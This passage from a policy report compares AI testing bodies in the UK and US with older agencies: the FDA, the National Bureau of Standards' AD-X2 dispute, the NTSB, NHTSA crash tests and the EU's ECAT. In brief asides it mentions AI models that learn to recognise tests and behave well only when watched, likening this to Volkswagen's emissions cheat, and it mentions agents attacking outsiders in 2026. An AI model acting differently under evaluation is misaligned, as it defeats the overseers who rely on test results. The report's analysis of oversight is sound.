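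Universities and nonprofits can do much of this research too, and the institute has already lost its chief scientist to a nonprofit. The institute's unusual advantages are its access to unreleased models and state secrets, and a research programme that needed neither would make no use of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against stretching the technical staff too thin. If the institute took on standards, procurement advice and new research while its best people were still rebuilding the cyber ranges, it might do all of them less well.

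## How older technical agencies won trust in their early years

Government scientists were testing other people's products long before 2023, and many had the same trouble with access, secrecy and angry companies as the AI testers. Five cases are useful comparisons. Four are American: food and drug regulation, a 1953 dispute at the National Bureau of Standards (which later became NIST), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and the car crash tests of the late 1970s. The fifth, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), is as new as the AI bodies.

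The four American bodies all survived and became well known, so their histories can show how a technical agency earned trust, but not how many others tried the same things and failed.

### Harvey Wiley's volunteers and the drug regulator

Harvey Wiley earned a scientific reputation long before the public knew of him. He was a professor of chemistry at Purdue University for nine years and, according to the FDA, became known for his work in analytical chemistry, especially the chemistry of sugar. In 1883 he moved to the Department of Agriculture in Washington, where he published a ten-part study of food adulteration between 1887 and 1902. Congress discussed food and drug bills for nearly two decades, while the public took little interest.

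That changed when Wiley began feeding preservatives to volunteers. Congress gave him $5,000 for the work in 1902, according to the FDA's *Harvey Wiley*. *The Poison Squad Revisited* (Junod, 2002) describes how young men, many of them chemists, joined in teams of twelve from December 1902. They agreed to eat only what Wiley's staff served, measure their drinking water and hand over their bodily waste for analysis. The staff gave them large doses of ordinary, easily obtained chemicals such as borax, formaldehyde and copper salts.

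The trials made Wiley famous but did not settle the scientific questions. Some volunteers felt ill for a while, but the group finished in fine health. Ira Remsen, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, later led attempts to reproduce the studies and disputed some of Wiley's conclusions. Newspapers were more interested in the story than in the science. A Washington Post writer named the volunteers the "Poison Squad", and reporters who couldn't get formal interviews questioned the cook through a basement window. Wiley learned to work with the press, and in 1906 Congress passed the first national food and drug law.

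The public could easily understand a test in which a man ate borax for dinner, and later the 20 hours of expert work in the UK institute's Mythos result, but that didn't make either result correct.

Wiley's successors still had little technical authority over medicines. Under the 1906 law they could act against false labels, but a maker could avoid trouble by making no disprovable claims. The officials often relied on a council of the American Medical Association to tell them which drugs worked, according to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency. The British taskforce similarly relied on outside expertise in 2023, when it brought in ARC Evals and other partners.

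The FDA got its most important power, to keep a drug off the market until it had reviewed the drug's safety, after a disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine containing a toxic chemical related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), politicians had already settled most of their arguments about a new law, but Congress had stalled. The deaths hastened the law, which passed in 1938.

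The FDA earned much of its technical reputation after it gained this power. Its officials worked with university professors and company researchers to develop new ways to evaluate drugs, and large controlled studies replaced doctors' testimonials. The medical association eventually gave up its own seal of approval. It makes sense that the reputation followed the power, because every company with a new drug now had to bring its evidence to the FDA, and the staff could learn from all of it. The UK institute, by contrast, has had to build its skill while asking for access to each model.

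In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor and pharmacologist who reviewed it, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate, worried about reports of nerve damage, and kept asking for more evidence. By the time the company gave up, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that her refusal was the "most vivid event" in building the agency's reputation. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to consider whether drugs worked as well as whether they were safe.

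Kelsey showed good technical judgement by refusing to accept weak evidence, but she became famous because of a harm she hadn't known about when she first held up the application. Carpenter (2007), in an early excerpt from *Reputation and Power*, treats the FDA's warm image as a protector and its reputation for scientific accuracy as two related things. Wiley's image as a protector was much stronger than his experiments justified. With thalidomide, the agency gained both at once, 60 years after the Poison Squad experiments began.

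An AI tester would find it hard to repeat Kelsey's success, even with the legal power to block releases. Other countries had allowed the drug, so Americans could see what she had spared them. Developers usually release a model in many countries at about the same time, so if one government delayed a launch everywhere, there would be no country with the model to compare against.

A small pilot between 1992 and 1994 also checked the FDA's technical work directly. The agency paid the nonprofit Mitre to review five supplements to drug applications, and Mitre reached the same recommendation as the FDA's staff every time. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, described the pilot in Issues in Science and Technology and put the cost at $20,000 to $70,000 per review. Five agreements out of five is encouraging but weak evidence, since the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate of agreement goes down to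 about 57%. Still, an AI testing body could afford a check like this, and it wouldn't have to publish anything secret if the outside reviewer were under the same confidentiality rules.

### The battery additive and the dismissed director

The National Bureau of Standards had plenty of technical skill when its crisis began. George Vinal had led its battery research since 1918 and written the standard textbook. His section had tested additives for car batteries since 1919 and had never found one that helped. The bureau published general warnings about additives but usually did not name brands. This protected it from complaints of favouritism, but any manufacturer could say that the warning didn't apply to its product. The UK institute created a similar problem when it withheld the names of five models in 2024.

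The bureau had already learned how much trouble a correct result could cause. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, an official history, describes the bureau's tests of Aquella, a waterproof paint, on four walls in the summer of 1942. The bureau rated two walls "excellent" and two "good", and marked the report confidential but not preliminary. By the following June it had lowered the ratings to three "good" and one "poor". The paint's promoters used the first report to win approval from a New York City board. After magazines also praised the paint, the bureau's director sent a letter correcting the claims to more than 20,000 people who asked about it, until the commerce secretary withdrew the letter.

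The far bigger dispute was over AD-X2, a powder that was supposed to revive dead car batteries. Jess Ritchie, a self-educated engineer from California, sold it with the support of a respected chemist and many satisfied customers. The bureau found that the powder was mostly two common salts. According to the historian Martin (2025), its scientists thought the improvements customers saw came from following Ritchie's instructions, which included charging the battery slowly.

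The bureau easily obtained AD-X2. A local business association sent samples, and two regulators, the Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office, later requested tests. In 1950 the bureau let a national business association name AD-X2 in a bulletin, which went out in 50,000 copies. NIST in one place calls this a breach of the bureau's long-standing policy, but concludes elsewhere that the bureau followed its policy throughout.

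Allen Astin, who became director after Vinal retired, tried to end the argument in 1952 with a test that Ritchie would have to accept:

1. Ritchie proposed a procedure, and the two sides negotiated changes.
2. Astin's staff put AD-X2 in half of the batteries, chosen at random, and left the others untreated.
3. Only Astin knew which were which, so the scientists taking measurements couldn't favour either group.
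4. A panel that included Ritchie's own people inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries.

The panel couldn't tell the plates apart, and the measurements showed no benefit. Astin later explained that if he had put AD-X2 in every battery instead of half of them, he would have seen the same recoveries as Ritchie's customers and might have credited the powder. An uplift study needs a group without the AI model for the same reason.

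Ritchie rejected the result anyway, saying he had never agreed to a late change in the rule for replacing acid with water. Astin thought Ritchie had agreed, but nobody had put it in writing. A tester who negotiates a method with a developer should get every change signed before the first run.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then ran its own tests for a Senate committee. In December 1952 the committee's staff issued a press release in which Ritchie's scientific consultant said the results proved AD-X2's value "beyond reasonable doubt". The release omitted an MIT professor's comment that he couldn't connect the effect to any benefit in normal use. The bureau tried to reproduce eight of MIT's findings and could confirm only one, that treated batteries made smaller bubbles while charging. The bubbles were smaller only when the acid was too weak for normal driving.

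By then a new administration was taking over. Sinclair Weeks, the incoming commerce secretary, had been on the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. On 24 February 1953 the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail marked "Fraudulent", but suspended the order three days later after Weeks intervened. On 4 March one of Weeks's assistant secretaries ordered the bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives, and on 24 March he asked Astin to resign. Weeks told senators that the bureau hadn't been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place".

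Scientists were furious, and as many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave, including people who worked on guided missiles. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president refused unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks gave way on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. He reinstated Astin permanently in August, after the bureau's outside advisers unanimously recommended it.

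The academy's committee didn't report until 30 October, two months after Astin got his job back, so the review helped him mainly because the academy could refuse to start it. The committee called the bureau's tests "excellent" and agreed that AD-X2 was without merit, according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953).

Martin considers the outcome a political and institutional victory rather than a victory for the bureau's evidence. Many senators never accepted the tests and kept asking how so many experienced businessmen could be wrong. Astin's explanations of controls and statistics gave them more to dispute. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order for good in August 1953, the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its own complaint in 1956, and Ritchie stayed in business.

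Sceptics had demanded a test in everyday use, and the bureau eventually had one, though it was tiny and its result came far too late for the senators. In July 1953 the bureau put a battery additive in three of six cells that supplied its own electricity. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had 3.5% of the capacity of the untreated ones.

An AI tester couldn't wait five years to settle a dispute. Scientists could keep testing AD-X2 because the powder was much the same in 1953 as in 1948. The frontier models of early 2021 were obsolete by 2026, so a developer that disputed a finding for that long would no longer need to overturn it.

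The bureau later stopped testing commercial products, but NIST's AI centre again names companies and judges what they sell. The centre answers to the same department as the bureau did, and the reported instruction in June 2026 to pause public reports closely resembles the order of March 1953. The main difference is that the centre's scientists have less leverage. Astin had hundreds of staff whom the armed forces needed, and national scientific societies supported him. The centre is much smaller, and both directors it lost in 2026 had barely started.

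### Accident investigators who can only recommend

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and gave it the accident investigators of an older aviation agency, so it had experienced staff from the first day. The NTSB finds out why an accident happened, publishes a report and recommends changes, but it cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline.

The board cannot regulate, but it has a legal right to examine wreckage and demand records, so it doesn't depend on voluntary access. People who cite it as a model for the UK institute can easily miss this difference.

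Manufacturers take part in investigations under what the board calls the party system. After an air crash, the board invites organisations with useful knowledge, such as the aircraft's maker, the airline and the pilots' union, to send technical staff. They help examine the wreckage and establish the facts, and can propose conclusions. The board's own staff then write the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause.

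Airlines and manufacturers have reason to challenge each other's accounts of an accident, since the airline may prefer to blame the aircraft and the manufacturer may prefer to blame the pilot. This reduces the risk that a manufacturer's engineers will steer investigators away from a fault in the aircraft. In an AI evaluation, the developer is often the only company involved. British testers drew on the knowledge of OpenAI's engineers through weekly meetings with the company in 2025, but no rival was there to contradict OpenAI.

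Belonging to the Department of Transportation weakened the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in its early years, because it often had to criticise the department's agencies. It became fully independent on 1 April 1975, according to the NTSB's *We Are All Safer* (2005). The UK institute is still part of the government, and the US centre reports to a department that promotes the companies the centre tests.

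The board also publishes the share of its recommendations that recipients accept. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) starts at 80.5% in 1988 and ends at 82.2% in 2008. These are probably running totals, because they never move by more than half a point from one year to the next. A 2003 NTSB statement supports this reading, giving a success rate of almost 82% for more than 12,100 recommendations made since 1967, compared with 81.9% for 2003 in the list. The rates therefore suggest that acceptance was high over the board's first two decades, but they don't show how quickly it reached that level. By 2019 the NTSB had made more than 14,900 recommendations and still put the share at over 80%.

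An agency can have a high adoption rate and still see serious failures, because a new warning label counts the same as an expensive redesign. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that some important aviation recommendations were delayed for years and others were never adopted, even as more people died in accidents. The organisations that receive the recommendations have limited money and other priorities.

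Even so, the figure is more informative than anything the UK institute publishes about its vulnerability reports. The transport secretary must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days, and outsiders can see which ones remain open. AI developers have no such duty to answer testers publicly. The institute could publish how many problems it reported, how many the developer fixed and how many the developer declined to fix, without describing any of them.

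The board works best as a model for investigating things that have already gone wrong. After a crash, nobody disputes that there was a danger, whereas AI testers often warn of harm that hasn't happened. The agents' attacks on outsiders in July 2026 were much more like an accident, but the UK institute chose its own reviewer, which would be very odd in an aviation investigation.

### Crashing cars and publishing the score

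In 1979 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began publishing crash-test results for cars sold in the United States. A 1972 law had called for information that would let buyers compare cars. The agency already required cars to protect their occupants in a 30 mph crash. For the new tests, it drove cars into a wall at 35 mph, which involves about 36% more energy.

NHTSA bought the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer couldn't refuse to supply one or send a specially strengthened one. AI testers can do much the same with an open-weight model. A chatbot on general sale is only partly comparable, because its developer can watch the tests on its own servers and change the model the next day, while a carmaker couldn't alter a car NHTSA had already bought. Buying from dealers didn't solve the problem of early access either, because people were already driving the car models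 that failed.

The scores came from dummies in the front seats. One measure, the head injury criterion (HIC), combines how hard the head slows down with how long this lasts:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here t₁ and t₂ are two moments in the crash, in seconds, and a is the head's average deceleration between them, in multiples of gravity (g). A head that slows at a steady 80 g for 0.02 seconds scores about 1,145. If a better design makes the same change of speed take twice as long, the deceleration falls to 40 g and the score falls to about 405. Engineers could lower the score a lot with a softer front end or a better seat belt.

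Buyers didn't need to know the technical details, because each car either passed or failed. A car passed if both dummies had a HIC below 1,000 and a chest deceleration below 60 g, according to a car-safety blog post, *Part 1 Early Years 1979 1986* (2012). The post counts 25 vehicles tested in the first year, with an average driver HIC of 1,223, which is a failing score.

Accounts of the launch differ. The blog dates the first test to 21 May 1979 and the first results to 15 October. An insider's account published by NRSPP, an Australian road safety partnership, describes a huge press conference in Washington early that spring, with results for 1978 models. Both may be right. Officials named the New Car Assessment Program only after the press conference, and the blog may count only tests under that name.

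The insider recalled that Japanese manufacturers had done badly in the tests and arrived with statements about how they would improve their cars. These were only promises, but the companies made them before most customers had heard of the tests. The UK institute's reports to OpenAI in 2025 also led to repairs, though OpenAI was responding to private findings rather than bad publicity.

Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA, also hired for the ability to explain results, a skill the AI bodies have rarely advertised for. She gave that job to Jack Gillis, a former public relations man from the agency's fuel economy department. According to *The US Invented Life Saving Car Safety Ratings Now They're Useless*, he had less than a year to produce *The Car Book* before January 1981, when a new president might take office. Gillis later looked through an old copy and said most of the cars "simply failed".

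Carmakers reasonably objected that a single crash at one speed couldn't show how safe a car was in ordinary driving. NHTSA didn't have a good answer until 1994. Its researchers compared test scores with deaths in real head-on collisions and found that belted drivers in cars with good scores were roughly 20% to 25% less likely to die than those in cars with poor scores. AI testers don't yet have comparable real-world evidence for their hacking tests.

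The programme changed how companies designed cars. The Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019) credits the published results with making manufacturers compete on safety. Gillis was running the federation by then, so it wasn't neutral, but it also complained that the star ratings had become too generous to be useful. Others argue that companies now tune their cars to one unusually severe crash. Crashes that severe accounted for under a tenth of serious injuries to belted occupants between 1994 and 2015.

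Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it ended. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and American regulators exposed the programming in 2015. The problem is harder with AI, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know. But the remedy is similar, which is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

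### A young European unit with legal power behind it

The European Commission opened ECAT in Seville in April 2023, inside its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre. ECAT's data scientists and social scientists help enforce the Digital Services Act, which puts special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. They study how a platform's algorithms determine what people see.

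The Commission can demand data, carry out inspections and require a company to explain its algorithms. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ECAT therefore doesn't have to negotiate for access. It also began inside an established scientific organisation, as the US centre did at NIST.

Its subject is much closer to AI than batteries or cars are. A platform can change its recommendation algorithm every day, shows different things to different users, and doesn't sell copies of the algorithm. A researcher can set up artificial accounts and record what the platform recommends, but may not learn why. Officials with legal powers can also ask for the company's internal records and check them against what the accounts were shown. Such records would be very useful to the UK institute when it suspects that a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

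It is hard to tell how good ECAT is, because the Commission issues decisions in its own name. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. None of these required ECAT to prove what a recommendation algorithm does to people. If a platform challenged a finding of that kind in court, the case would seriously test the scientists' methods. Until that happens, ECAT, much like the EU's AI Office, has better access than the British testers but little public proof of what its staff can do with it.

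### The seven bodies side by side

The last column of the table is approximate because different audiences came to trust each body at different times, and some never did. The comparison also slightly favors the older agencies, which had decades to recover from early mistakes, while the two AI bodies have had three years.

| Body | Who did the work | How it got what it tested | Method | First serious test of its standing | How long trust took |
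|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US food and drug regulation | Chemists, later also doctors and pharmacologists | Used common preservatives; from 1938, companies had to apply | Feeding trials, later reviews of controlled studies | Remsen's challenge to Wiley's results | Fame almost at once; 36 years to control over new drugs; 60 to thalidomide |
| National Bureau of Standards | Career battery scientists | Samples from regulators and business groups | Laboratory tests with untreated batteries for comparison | Dismissal of its director in 1953 | Scientists already trusted it; many senators never accepted the AD-X2 result |
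| NTSB | Experienced accident investigators | Legal right to wreckage and records | Shared fact-finding, its own analysis, published reports | Belonging to a department it had to criticise | Eight years to independence; about 80% of recommendations accepted by 1988 |
| US crash tests | Engineers and a publicist | Bought cars from dealers | Crash at 35 mph, with a pass or fail | Carmakers' objections to a single test | Some makers promised changes at once; 15 years to link scores with deaths |
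| ECAT | Data scientists and social scientists | The Commission's legal powers over large platforms | Studies of algorithms and company data | None in public so far | Too early to judge |
| UK institute | Researchers from AI companies, universities and intelligence agencies | Voluntary access, plus public models | Question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming, cyber ranges | Companies' failure to give early access, revealed in April 2024 | Under two years for developers to act on its findings; about two and a half for wide use of the Mythos result |
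| US centre | A small team of outside hires, with experts from other agencies | Voluntary agreements, plus downloaded Chinese models | Benchmarks, agent tasks, red-teaming | The disputed DeepSeek report of 2025 | Under two years for OpenAI to act on its findings; still disputed elsewhere |
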